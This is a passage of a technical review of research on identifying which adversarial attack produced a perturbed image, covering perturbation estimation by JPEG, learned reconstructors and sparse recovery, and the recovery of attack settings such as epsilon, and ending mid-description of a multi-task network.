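At least three studies had already classified attacks on images in 2021, before Nicholson and Emanuele claimed to show "for the first time" that a classifier can sort perturbations by attack.

Dotter and colleagues, at the research organisation MITRE, published theirs in January of that year. They trained a small network to identify which of FGSM, DeepFool and C&W had produced an attacked image, given only that image. For the L2 versions of these attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 70% and 78%, depending on the victim model, compared with 33% for guessing. In March, Goebel and colleagues classified attacked ImageNet pictures by algorithm (FGSM or PGD), settings and victim model, and reached 92.8% accuracy on 13 classes, including one for untouched images. Both groups also believed they were the first.

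*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, October 2021) is the closest precedent, and showed that true perturbations contain enough information to identify an attack. Given the true perturbation and the attacked image, its classifier recognised the attack in 94.2% of cases on CIFAR-10.

Moayeri and Feizi (2021) also worked on this problem, in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*. They sorted ImageNet pictures into eight types of attack with 40.7% accuracy after training on only 25 examples of each. Guessing would score 12.5%. They cite two earlier papers on classifying attacks by type. In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) classified attacks against systems that identify speakers by voice,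 with up to 90% accuracy.

Earlier work had also trained on the perturbation instead of the attacked input. *AdvEst* (2022) found that this worked better for speech because it removed irrelevant information about the original recording. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (2022) trained a classifier on perturbations that another network had extracted from images attacked with PGD, C&W and DeepFool.

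In later work, Choi and colleagues cite Goebel and colleagues for tracing an attacked image to a family of attacks. They also cite a later version of Souri and colleagues' work for the finding that perturbations contain patterns specific to the attacker.

Nicholson and Emanuele made a substantial contribution, though not the first demonstration. Their classifier identified the algorithm, the norm and the bound together from the true perturbation alone. They also included a black-box attack, which none of the three earlier image studies had done, and gave it the same bounds as two white-box attacks.

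## Estimating the perturbation when only the attacked image is available

Computing the true perturbation requires the original image, which a defender rarely has. The defender usually has only the attacked image x′, in which the photograph has a much larger variance than the perturbation. For example, a photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels has a variance of 2,500, while an FGSM perturbation has a variance of about 64 at 8/255 and about 1 at 1/255.

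The usual remedy has three steps:

1. Reconstruct an approximation x̂ of the clean image from x′, using a method that tends to remove adversarial perturbations.
2. Subtract it from the attacked image to get the estimated perturbation, δ̂ = x′ − x̂.
3. Train the attack classifier on δ̂.

Since x′ = x + δ, the second step gives δ̂ = δ + (x − x̂), which is the true perturbation plus the reconstruction error. In the table's example, a row of pixels crosses an edge from dark (100) to light (160), and the attack changes every pixel by 3 levels. The reconstruction replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The table omits the row's two end pixels, which were 103 and 163 after the attack.

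| Pixel | Original x | True δ | Attacked x′ | Reconstruction x̂ | Lost detail x − x̂ | Estimate δ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | −3 | 97 | 101 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 100 | +3 | 103 | 99 | +1 | +4 |
| 4 | 100 | −3 | 97 | 119 | −19 | −22 |
| 5 | 160 | −3 | 157 | 139 | +21 | +18 |
| 6 | 160 | +3 | 163 | 159 | +1 | +4 |
| 7 | 160 | −3 | 157 | 161 | −1 | −4 |

Away from the edge, the estimate has the right signs and nearly the right size. At the edge, averaging blurs the photograph, and the lost detail is six or seven times as large as the perturbation. The estimate at pixel 5 has the wrong sign.

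A reconstruction identical to x′ would give an estimate of zero everywhere, and a uniform grey one would leave the whole picture in the estimate. Useful methods fall between these extremes. They remove most of the photograph, which makes the rest easier for a network to learn from, but they add no information because δ̂ depends only on x′. Other researchers have tried to suppress the photograph without reconstructing it, using Laplacian filters or statistics of neighbouring pixel values.

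### JPEG and compressed sensing

Nicholson and Emanuele compared two ready-made reconstruction methods on their 17 classes, training four networks on each kind of input.

| Input to the attack classifier | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 54.84% | 15.62 |
| Estimate from compressed sensing | 55.39% | 1.87 |
| Estimate from JPEG, quality 25 | 84.49% | 1.46 |
| Estimate from JPEG, quality 75 | 85.05% | 0.83 |
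| True perturbation | 99.4% | 0.15 |

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, which range from uniform brightness to fine checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size set for that pattern. The steps are mostly larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice, so the strengths of many fine patterns round to zero. Subtracting the decompressed image from x′ leaves the part that the rounding removed.

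That part should resemble δ much more closely in smooth areas of the photograph than in textured ones. Suppose JPEG's step for some pattern is 20. In a smooth area such as sky, the photograph might contain the pattern at a strength of 3, to which the attack adds 4. The total of 7 rounds to 0, leaving an estimate of 7, more than half of which comes from the attack. In a textured area, the photograph might contain the pattern at a strength of 48. Adding 4 gives 52, which rounds to 60 and leaves an estimate of −8. Without the attack, 48 would have rounded to 40 and left +8, so a small positive change has flipped the sign of the estimate.

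The quality setting controls the size of the steps, which in the common libjpeg software are about four times as large at quality 25 as at quality 75. Yet the two accuracies differ by only 0.56 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of either, probably because the smaller steps already remove most weak perturbations. In a greyscale image, an FGSM perturbation at 1/255 with effectively random signs gives each pattern a strength of about 1, while the smallest step at quality 75 is 5. Larger steps then mainly add more of the photograph to the estimate, which seems to have little effect on the attack classifier's accuracy.

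Estimating the perturbation with JPEG works less well when the perturbation is very faint. In Nicholson and Emanuele's follow-up test with extra, smaller L2 bounds, accuracy fell to 72.11% with JPEG at quality 75, but was still 97.18% with the true perturbations. The faintest of these attacks change a typical pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness level, whereas JPEG's errors are often several levels.

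Compressed sensing rebuilds an image from a random sample of its pixels. It looks for a small number of wave patterns that together reproduce the sampled pixels, by minimising

‖b − SDχ‖₂ + λ‖χ‖₁

Here b holds the sampled pixels and χ the strengths of the patterns. D turns those strengths into an image, and S picks out the sampled positions. The last term, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute strengths, pushes most of them to zero. The reconstruction is x̂ = Dχ. An irregular perturbation is hard to build from a few patterns, so the reconstruction should leave it out.

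Hair, grass and other fine textures are also hard to build from a few patterns, so the reconstruction loses them too, and they probably dominate the estimate. The random choice of pixels adds variation unrelated to the attack. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that a learned estimator might do better if it incorporated JPEG's model of human vision. They also point to evidence that attacks concentrate their changes in particular channels of the colour space JPEG uses.

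Compressed sensing and the unprocessed image gave nearly the same mean accuracy but very different standard deviations. All four networks performed about equally badly with compressed sensing, which suggests that the input limited them. Accuracy with the unprocessed image varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The 95% confidence interval for the mean of those four runs is about 30% to 80%, so it is unclear from this experiment which input is better.

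The results do show that JPEG helps. The four runs on unprocessed images had a mean of 54.84% and a standard deviation of 15.62, so none can have scored above 82%. By the same arithmetic, no run with JPEG at quality 75 can have scored below 83%, so every one of those runs beat every run on unprocessed images.

The training procedure may explain part of the instability. Training stopped after four checks, 400 batches apart, without a new best accuracy. That is about 1.6 passes through the data, so a network that was slow to learn to separate the perturbation from the photograph could have stopped on a plateau. The 54.84% figure may therefore underestimate what a network could learn from attacked images if training waited longer for an improvement.

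### Learning to reconstruct the image

JPEG's designers chose its steps to suit human eyes. A network can instead learn from pairs of clean and attacked images what to remove. Souri and colleagues built such a system, REDRL (Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning). Its reconstructor produces x̂, and its attack classifier receives δ̂ and x′. Skip connections, which feed a layer's input past it unchanged, could carry the perturbation into the reconstruction, so the reconstructor has none.

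Four losses train the system at the same time:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | Differences in pixel values between x̂ and the clean image x | 0.01 |
| Feature reconstruction | Differences between x̂ and x inside VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet | 0.1 |
| Image classification | A frozen image classifier labelling x̂ differently from x | 1 |
| Attack classification | A wrong attack label | 1 |

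The losses have different scales, so their weights do not directly show how much each loss matters. Training requires clean originals, but the finished system takes only x′ as input.

The six classes were PGD, DeepFool, C&W under the L2 norm, C&W under the L∞ norm, a small patch with bounded changes, and clean images. This task is simpler than the 17-class one because the labels leave out ε, but it is harder in other respects, since each attack class mixes perturbations computed on several victim models, often with several settings. The data also include failed attacks. For example, one victim model, a ResNet50, still labelled 79% of the patched CIFAR-10 images correctly.

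Souri and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel pictures. Random guessing would give 16.7% accuracy if the perturbation classes were equally large.

| Input to the attack classifier | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Attacked image and estimated perturbation | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Attacked image and true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |

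On CIFAR-10, the estimate was as useful as the true perturbation. Much of the gain over using the image alone came from clean images. The classifier recognised only 12% of them as clean from the image alone, but all of them with the estimate. Clean images are trivial to identify from the true perturbation, since their δ is zero everywhere.

Reconstruction recovered less accuracy on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet50's accuracy on PGD images from 2.1% to 90.9%, close to its 94.0% on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 0.3% to only 37.8%, compared with 65.1% on clean images. Tiny ImageNet's pictures are more varied, which makes them harder to reconstruct. Souri and colleagues also blame its weaker image classifiers, which give the reconstructor less useful feedback.

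### Why DeepFool scored higher with the estimate

For DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, the classifier given the estimated perturbation was right 75.3% of the time, but the one given the true perturbation was right only 64.0% of the time. This is surprising because the estimate is computed from x′, which both classifiers received, so the second classifier had all the information the first had, and more.

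The results for the two C&W attacks suggest an explanation. The table also includes versions of REDRL that Souri and colleagues trained without some of the losses. The last column is a simple average.

| Input or version | DeepFool | C&W, L2 | C&W, L∞ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True perturbation | 64.0% | 96.4% | 92.7% | 84.4% |
| REDRL, all four losses | 75.3% | 66.3% | 57.7% | 66.4% |
| Without the feature loss | 71.9% | 61.5% | 53.8% | 62.4% |
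| Without the image-classification loss | 93.8% | 60.2% | 43.0% | 65.7% |
| Pixel and attack losses only | 87.1% | 58.7% | 42.9% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and C&W under the L2 norm both look for very small perturbations, so a classifier can easily confuse them. If it chooses DeepFool whenever it is unsure, it will score well on DeepFool and badly on C&W. The two versions with the highest DeepFool scores also have the lowest C&W scores, so their advantage on DeepFool probably reflects how the classifier resolved doubtful cases. Averaged over the three attacks, the classifier does far better with the true perturbation than with any estimate.

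The way REDRL trains its reconstructor may also contribute. The attack-classification loss updates both the reconstructor and the attack classifier, which Souri and colleagues intended so that δ̂ would carry information useful for recognising attacks. But the loss does not require that information to resemble δ. If the reconstructor learned to detect DeepFool, it could make its reconstructions of DeepFool images slightly darker, and the attack classifier could identify the attack from the brightness of δ̂. The classifier given the true perturbation had no reconstructor that could add such a signal to its input.

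This does no harm if the only goal is to name a known attack. It matters more to an investigator who wants to treat δ̂ as a picture of what the attacker did, or to compare it with a new attack. Training the reconstructor without the attack loss, freezing it, and then training an attack classifier on its output would separate the two roles. The versions in the table can't separate them because they all used the attack loss. PRAT, by Ambati and colleagues, also extracts a learned signature from the attacked image.

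*Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly where estimation fails. The team used perturbations to predict three properties of the victim model, such as its activation function. Each property had three options, so guessing would score 33.3%. They first trained an estimator to predict δ, then trained it jointly with the classifier while still penalising the estimate's distance from δ. The table shows their results for PGD under the L2 norm on Tiny ImageNet. The second column gives the size of the change per value if each bound is spread evenly over the 12,288 values in an image.

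| L2 bound | Largest root-mean-square change, in levels | Attacked image | Estimated δ | True δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 35.55% | 35.68% | 99.68% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 35.52% | 54.56% | 99.71% |
| 0.75 | 1.73 | 35.56% | 81.33% | 99.71% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 43.48% | 88.81% | 99.64% |

The true perturbation identifies the victim model almost perfectly at every bound, but the estimate is nearly useless at the smallest bound and very good at the largest, so accuracy is limited by the estimation. On CIFAR-10, where the same bound of 0.25 is spread over a quarter as many values, the estimate reached 62.20%. Larger photographs spread the same bound over many more values, which makes the perturbation harder to estimate.

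### Testing the estimate itself

An attack classifier's accuracy is an indirect measure of how good an estimate is. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a reconstructor without attack labels and tested its output in other ways. Their method, CDD-RED (class-discriminative denoising for reverse engineering of deceptions), uses a denoising network and two kinds of loss. The first is the average absolute difference between x̂ and x. The second, prediction alignment, uses a fixed image classifier and has two parts:

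- The classifier should give x̂ the same label as the clean image x.
- It should give x + δ̂ the same label as the attacked image x′.

The second part tests δ̂ directly, because adding a good estimate to the original image should reproduce the attack. Training also includes image changes such as cropping and mixing pieces of different images, to help the network generalise.

The next table compares CDD-RED with a network trained only to reduce pixel error and with denoised smoothing, an earlier defence that also trains for the correct label on clean images. Each distance is the average L2 distance between x̂ and x.

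| Method | Distance | x̂ gets the same label as x | x + δ̂ gets the same label as x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error only | 9.32 | 42.80% | 71.97% |
| Denoised smoothing | 19.19 | 86.64% | 72.47% |
| CDD-RED | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |

The victim model still mislabeled more than half of the images cleaned by the network with the lowest pixel error. A small remnant of δ can be enough to fool the model, yet it barely raises the average pixel error.

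A poor estimate can still restore the right label. Gong and colleagues tried to undo PGD attacks by running PGD again toward the correct class, which an investigator may not know. With 20 steps and a bound of 20/255, this restored the original label for 99.8% of images. But it moved the images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 20.60 to 27.53, and adding the resulting δ̂ to the originals reproduced the attacked label only 4.8% of the time. The second PGD run had found a new perturbation instead of undoing the first. The recovered labels in REDRL's tests are therefore weak evidence that its δ̂ is accurate.

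On the same images, CDD-RED reduced the distance to 11.73. Because δ̂ − δ = x − x̂, the error in the estimated perturbation was the same size, which is 57% of the size of the perturbation itself. These perturbations were often strong. The training data included PGD at bounds of up to about 40/255, five times the largest L∞ bound in the 17-class dataset, so we can infer little about attacks at 1/255 from an average over that range.

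Gong and colleagues also compared heat maps of the regions that influence a classifier's answer, and CDD-RED's matched those of the true images better than the two alternatives did. None of these measures shows how well an attack classifier would do with the estimates. In an appendix, however, they sketch a way to name an attack without training such a classifier:

1. Reconstruct x̂ from the suspicious image and subtract it to get δ̂.
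2. Attack x̂ with every combination of algorithm and victim model in a library.
3. Run each result through the same denoiser and subtract, to get an estimated perturbation for each combination.
4. Choose the combination whose estimate points in the direction most similar to δ̂, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

Using the denoiser to estimate both the suspicious perturbation and the library ones is sensible because it distorts them in similar ways. In the paper's example, a PGD attack on AlexNet, which was not in the library, matched PGD on VGG19, the most similar network in the library. One example cannot establish an error rate. The method also needs a new set of attacks for every image, which would be slow with a large library.

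### Solving for the image and the attack together

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, avoid training a reconstructor by solving for x and δ at once. Their goal is to identify the norm of an attack from three options: L∞, L2 and L1, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The method relies on two collections of examples, called dictionaries. D_s contains clean training images, grouped by subject. D_a contains perturbations that the defender computed by attacking training images, grouped by subject and norm. The model is

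x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

where c_s and c_a hold the weight of each example. Many choices of weights could reproduce x′, so the method looks for one that uses few groups. It minimises the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors, with one vector per group, which tends to set whole groups to zero. This is block-sparse recovery. For a photograph of one person attacked under the L2 norm, the ideal solution uses only clean photographs of that person and L2 perturbations of those photographs. The active group in D_a then reveals the norm.

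The structure of some networks gives the assumption about D_a some support. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. Gradients at images in the same region are therefore combinations of the same few directions, so a new perturbation should resemble a mixture of known ones.

The paper proves that the method finds the correct subject and norm when the dictionaries meet a geometric condition. Across all mixtures of examples from the two correct groups, the largest angle to the correct examples must be smaller than the smallest angle to the wrong ones, using a version of the angle designed for groups. In other words, the correct examples must cover their own space densely, and all the others must point well away from it.

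Attacks under different norms are hard to tell apart because their perturbations can point in similar directions. A one-step L2 attack moves the image along the gradient g, and a one-step L∞ attack moves it along sign(g). If the values of g follow a bell curve, these two directions are only about 37 degrees apart, while two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart.

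The method named the norm correctly for only 55.7% of attacks on Extended YaleB, a set of face photographs chosen because it fits the model's assumptions, and 51.93% on MNIST. Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. The method was much better at identifying the person, doing so correctly in 96.3% of attacked YaleB photographs, compared with 24.3% for the undefended network. Identifying the person evidently requires a much less precise separation of x and δ than identifying the norm does.

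The assumption that clean images are mixtures of a few training images suits faces under different lighting but not varied photographs. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) replaces D_s with the generator of a GAN, a network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic image. The algorithm alternates between adjusting z and adjusting the attack weights until the generated image and the perturbation add up to x′.

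| Dataset | Block-sparse method | With a GAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.93% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 33.33% | 49.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.66% | 56% |

The CIFAR-10 test used only 100 images. Thaker and colleagues suspect that the attack dictionary now limits accuracy there, because its justification covers fully connected networks and the victim was a more complex WideResNet. The paper proves that the search gets closer to an exact solution by at least a constant factor per step, if one exists and the gradient stays large enough throughout. This does not guarantee a correct attack label, and the paper checks the gradient condition only on small artificial networks.

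Both versions depend on a dictionary of attacks that the defender already knows. SHERLOC, by Choi and colleagues, learns the structure of an attacker's perturbations instead of assuming it.

### Why a better image generator may not help

In an approach called purification, defenders already clean attacked images with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models are much stronger generators than those GANs, but Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves images further from the originals. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, purification raised the average L2 distance to the clean image from 1.077 to 3.641. Subtracting the purified image from the attacked one would therefore give an estimate whose error is more than three times as large as the perturbation.

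Purification also involves random noise, so the estimate would differ from run to run. Liu and Wei found that the changes made by repeated runs on one image had an average correlation of only 0.22. A sampling method without this randomness did only slightly better, raising the distance from 1.080 to 2.810.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely restores the original image and more often suppresses or redirects the perturbation. It also reports that JPEG and simple blurring leave clean images nearly unchanged, while diffusion models alter their structure. This favours JPEG for estimating δ, because any change the purifier makes to the clean content ends up in the estimate.

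Diffusion might still be usable if the noise is held fixed. Liu and Wei found that purification with fixed noise shrank the typical distance between slightly different versions of an image and the centre of their group from 1.004 to 0.241. A clean image and its attacked version would then have nearly the same reconstruction, so x′ − x̂ would contain most of δ, plus a larger error that depends mainly on the photograph. The JPEG results suggest that an attack classifier might learn to ignore that error, but Liu and Wei studied robustness and did not try to classify attacks.

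## Estimating epsilon and other attack settings

The name of an attack algorithm comes from a short list, while ε can be any positive number. If an attacker runs PGD at 5/255, no label in the 17-class dataset is right, and the closest is 4/255. Attacks with neighbouring bounds also produce similar perturbations, which for FGSM differ only in size.

A perturbation's size is easy to measure when the original image is available. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports the L∞ norms of perturbations computed under a bound of 8/255 against models that take both images and text. The largest norm was exactly 8/255 in every group of results, and the averages were just below it.

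An estimated perturbation is harder to measure because the reconstruction error adds to its size. Suppose the error has a root-mean-square value of 5 brightness levels and is unrelated to the attack. The estimated perturbation for FGSM then has a size of √(25 + 1) = 5.1 levels at 1/255, 5.4 at 2/255, and 9.4 at 8/255. Doubling the smallest bound increases the estimate by only 6%, and the error probably varies by much more between a photograph of sky and one of grass. The algorithm is also harder to name at small bounds. Ambati and colleagues recognised FGSM in 74.9% of cases at ε = 2 and 94.5% at ε = 16.

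Minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool and C&W have no ε to recover. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, makes the same point about attacks that see only the victim model's final label. These attacks start from an image that already fools the model and move it gradually closer to the original, so a fixed bound does not apply. An investigator can still estimate the perturbation's size or try to recover another setting, such as C&W's confidence κ.

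### Adding closely spaced bounds

Nicholson and Emanuele ran their follow-up test because their classifiers made more mistakes at small bounds, especially with PGD under the L2 norm. They added L2 bounds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which brought the number of classes to 21.

| Input to the attack classifier | 17 classes | 21 classes |
|---|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% ± 0.15 | 97.18% ± 1.96 |
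| Estimate from JPEG, quality 75 | 85.05% ± 0.83 | 72.11% ± 1.65 |

With the true perturbations, the error rate rose from 0.6% to 2.8%, which is still low for bounds as close as 0.25 and 0.3. If all classes were the same size, the JPEG classifiers got the equivalent of 14.5 classes right in the first test and 15.1 in the second, even though the second had four more classes.

The new bounds are smaller than most of the old ones and also closer together, so the test cannot show which change made the results worse. Adding only 0.05 and 0.1 would mainly test the effect of small bounds. Adding 1.2 and 1.4 would test the effect of close spacing at a size where JPEG estimates work better.

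Accuracy also counts near misses, such as predicting 0.3 when the true bound is 0.25, as complete failures. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest combining classification with regression, which predicts a number. Object detectors already do both, labeling each object and predicting the coordinates of the box around it.

### Recovering settings from attacked images

Dotter and colleagues had tried to recover attack settings two years earlier, using only the attacked images. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and MNIST as victim models, and kept only the successful attacks. Their attack classifier had six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

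The classifier told FGSM, DeepFool and C&W apart on CIFAR-10 with at least 70% accuracy when all three used the L2 norm. Its accuracy fell to between 50% and 58% when FGSM and DeepFool used the L∞ norm. FGSM was the easiest to recognise. The classifier did worst on L∞ DeepFool images made to attack VGG16, recognising only 10% of them.

In the tests on attack settings, the classifier chose among versions of a single attack that differed only in their settings, with the norm and victim model held fixed. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three victim models. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time for FGSM and DeepFool.

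| Attack | Setting | Values | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | ε | 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 | 67–70% | 32% |
| FGSM, L2 | ε | 1, 2, 5 | 48–53% | 42–88% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | Overshoot | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 28–36% | 91–100% |
| DeepFool, L2 | Overshoot | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 32–33% | 49% |
| C&W, L2 | Learning rate and confidence | Three of each | 50–68% | 46–57% |

The overshoot sets how much DeepFool lengthens the perturbation at the end of the attack. Compared with an overshoot of 0.01, an overshoot of 0.1 makes the perturbation only 9% longer, and an overshoot of 1 roughly doubles it. Since the distance to the decision boundary varies between images, a long perturbation could come from either a large overshoot or an image far from the boundary. It is therefore unsurprising that accuracy at predicting the overshoot is at chance level on CIFAR-10.

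The MNIST result for FGSM under the L∞ norm is surprising, because a few lines of code should be able to find ε without a neural network. The three bounds correspond to about 8, 26 and 51 brightness levels, and most of an MNIST image is pure black background. FGSM raises a black pixel to exactly ε where the gradient is positive and leaves it black where the gradient is negative, since the pixel cannot get any darker. The most common nonzero brightness in the background should therefore be ε.

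Dotter and colleagues explain this result by saying that these datasets differ only in the magnitude of the perturbation, and that their classifier could not distinguish the magnitudes. But the same kind of classifier did much better with the same three bounds on CIFAR-10, whose backgrounds are busier. On MNIST, it also identified DeepFool's overshoot almost perfectly under the L∞ norm. Guo and colleagues later reached 98.85% on FGSM attacks on MNIST with a classifier that had to choose among 20 bounds and also name the algorithm and the victim model.

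Judging from the published numbers, the most likely cause seems to be a failure in training or data preparation. The network scored 32% for all three victim models, about what it would score by giving every image the same label. Its accuracy on the training images would help identify the cause. If that was also about 33%, the network never learned the task, but if it was high, the training and test data probably differed in some way.

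### Averaging over class probabilities

Goebel and colleagues looked for a way to estimate settings that never appeared in training. They compared three inputs for the attack classifier, all computed without the original image:

- The attacked image itself.
- A Laplacian-filtered image, in which the sum of a pixel's eight neighbours minus eight times the pixel replaces each value. In a uniform area the result is zero. If an attack raises one pixel there by 3 levels, the result at that pixel is −24.
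- Co-occurrence matrices, which count how often each pair of brightness values appears in adjacent pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the counts cluster around the diagonal of the matrix, and an attack spreads them out. Horizontal and vertical pairs in three colour channels give six matrices of 256 by 256 entries.

One of the 13 classes was untouched images, and the other 12 were six attack settings against each of two victim models, VGG16 and ResNet50. The FGSM classes used step sizes of 1 and 3 brightness levels, and the step size in FGSM is the same as ε. The PGD classes combined step sizes of 1 and 3 with runs of 8 and 16 steps. Step sizes of 2 and runs of 12 steps appeared only in the test data.

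To estimate a setting, the method chooses the most probable attack and averages the settings of its classes, weighted by their probabilities:

estimate = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and sᵢ its setting. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities to the PGD classes, adding up the two victim models, and the remaining 0.10 to other classes:

| PGD class | Probability |
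|---|---|
| Step size 1, 8 steps | 0.10 |
| Step size 1, 16 steps | 0.20 |
| Step size 3, 8 steps | 0.30 |
| Step size 3, 16 steps | 0.30 |

The estimated step size is (0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 3) / 0.90 = 2.3, and the estimated number of steps is (0.40 × 8 + 0.50 × 16) / 0.90 = 12.4, neither of which is the value for any class.

The method relies on the classifier dividing its probability sensibly between the classes on either side of an unfamiliar setting. The cross-entropy loss doesn't encourage this, because it rewards a probability close to 1 on the correct class. If the true number of steps is 12 but the classifier gives 98% to 16 steps and 2% to 8, the estimate is 15.8. An average of 8 and 16 also can't lie outside that range, a limit that Goebel and colleagues acknowledge.

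The reported errors are root-mean-square errors (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The third column below gives the RMSE from always guessing the middle of a setting's three values, assuming all three are equally common. For the number of steps, the errors would be 4, 0 and 4, so the RMSE would be √(32/3) ≈ 3.27.

| Setting | Values tested | Always the middle value | Attacked image | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
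|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM step size | 1, 2, 3 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| PGD step size | 1, 2, 3 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| PGD number of steps | 8, 12, 16 | 3.27 | 4.17 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Every version estimated the number of steps less accurately than a constant guess of 12. The step size estimates were better than a constant guess, but a classifier that recognised 1 and 3 perfectly and always called 2 either 1 or 3 would have an RMSE of 0.58. The PGD results are at most slightly better than that, so they are weak evidence that averaging found the values in between.

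The RMSE of 4.17 suggests that, at a step size of 2, the classifier working from attacked images mistook 8 steps for 16 and 16 for 8 almost every time. This assumes that the nine combinations of step size and step count were equally common in the test. The classifier hardly ever confused 8 steps with 16 at the step sizes in its training data, and its estimates for images with 12 steps can't be off by more than 4. For the overall RMSE to reach 4.17, the estimates for the remaining images, with a step size of 2 and either 8 or 16 steps, must have had an RMSE above 7, out of a possible 8.

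A plausible reason is that the network had learned something closer to the total distance PGD could travel. Eight steps of 2 can move a pixel by 16 levels, as far as sixteen steps of 1. Sixteen steps of 2 can move it by 32 levels, which is closer to the 24 levels of eight steps of 3 than to 16. Training on more combinations of step count and step size would make this shortcut less useful.

The co-occurrence matrices gave the best estimates of both PGD settings and separated untouched images, FGSM and PGD better than the other inputs did. But they lost most of the information about which model a faint FGSM attack had targeted. With a step size of 1, the classifier attributed 75% of these attacks on VGG16 to ResNet50. The matrices discard the position of each pixel pair, so this loss would make sense if the targeted model mostly affects how the perturbation is arranged and ε mostly affects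 its size.

### Three hundred combined labels

Guo and colleagues tested combined labels with 300 classes, one for each combination of three algorithms, five victim models and 20 values of one setting per algorithm. The setting was ε for FGSM and PGD, from 10/255 to 200/255 in steps of 10/255, and κ for C&W, from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. Each class had 160 training images and 20 test images. The classifier received the attacked image, and its prediction counted as correct only if the algorithm, victim model and setting value were all right.

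| Attack | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 98.85% | 94.15% |
| PGD, L∞ | 80.90% | 63.45% |
| C&W, L2 | 12.70% | 26.05% |
| All | 64.15% | 61.22% |

Almost all the difficulty came from predicting the attack setting. When Guo and colleagues had the network predict only the algorithm and victim model, accuracy rose to 99.67% on MNIST and 97.90% on ImageNet. The total number of training images was still 48,000, but each of the 15 classes now had 3,200.

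Accuracy is highest for FGSM, lower for PGD and lowest for C&W, as expected from their perturbations. FGSM changes nearly every value by ε, PGD changes fewer values by ε, and C&W's κ affects the perturbation's size only indirectly.

A defender who has the victim model could probably recover κ more easily by running the attacked image through it. Raising the target class's lead in the raw scores above κ does not improve C&W's objective, so the lead should be close to κ if the attack has converged. This follows from the attack's definition, and Guo and colleagues did not test it.

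They object to combined labels mainly because each combination of algorithm, victim model and setting needs its own class. With 20 settings, two algorithms and three victim models need 120 classes, while five algorithms and eight victim models need 800. Dividing 48,000 training images among 800 classes would leave only 60 per class.

They also report that accuracy falls sharply as algorithms and victim models are added. Their smaller ImageNet tests suggest that the choice of attacks affects accuracy more than the number of classes does. The last column below shows the average of the published results for the same attacks and victim models in the 300-class test.

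| Attacks | Victim models | Accuracy with 120 classes | Same images within the 300-class test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | InceptionV3, ResNet18, VGG16 | 82.96% | 78.9% |
| FGSM and PGD | InceptionV3, ResNet50, VGG19 | 84.07% | 80.3% |
| FGSM and C&W | InceptionV3, ResNet18, VGG16 | 62.33% | 58.8% |
| PGD and C&W | InceptionV3, ResNet50, VGG19 | 48.04% | 45.9% |

Increasing the number of classes from 120 to 300 lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, while replacing FGSM with C&W in the tests with InceptionV3, ResNet50 and VGG19 lowered it by 36 points. The low accuracy at 300 classes therefore comes mostly from trying to estimate κ, though combined labels would still become impractical with enough algorithms and models.

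### Predicting the setting as a number

Guo and colleagues then replaced the 300 labels with one network that has three outputs. This is multi-task learning, in which several tasks share most of a network. Their version for ImageNet works as follows:

1. A ResNet101 converts the attacked image into feature maps, grids of numbers that describe its content.
2. A second module estimates how much the attack changed these feature maps. It learns this from pairs of clean and attacked images, but needs only the attacked image afterwards.
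3. One branch of the network specialises in the algorithm and its setting, and another in the victim model.
4. Two outputs choose the algorithm and the victim model from lists, and the third predicts the setting as a number.

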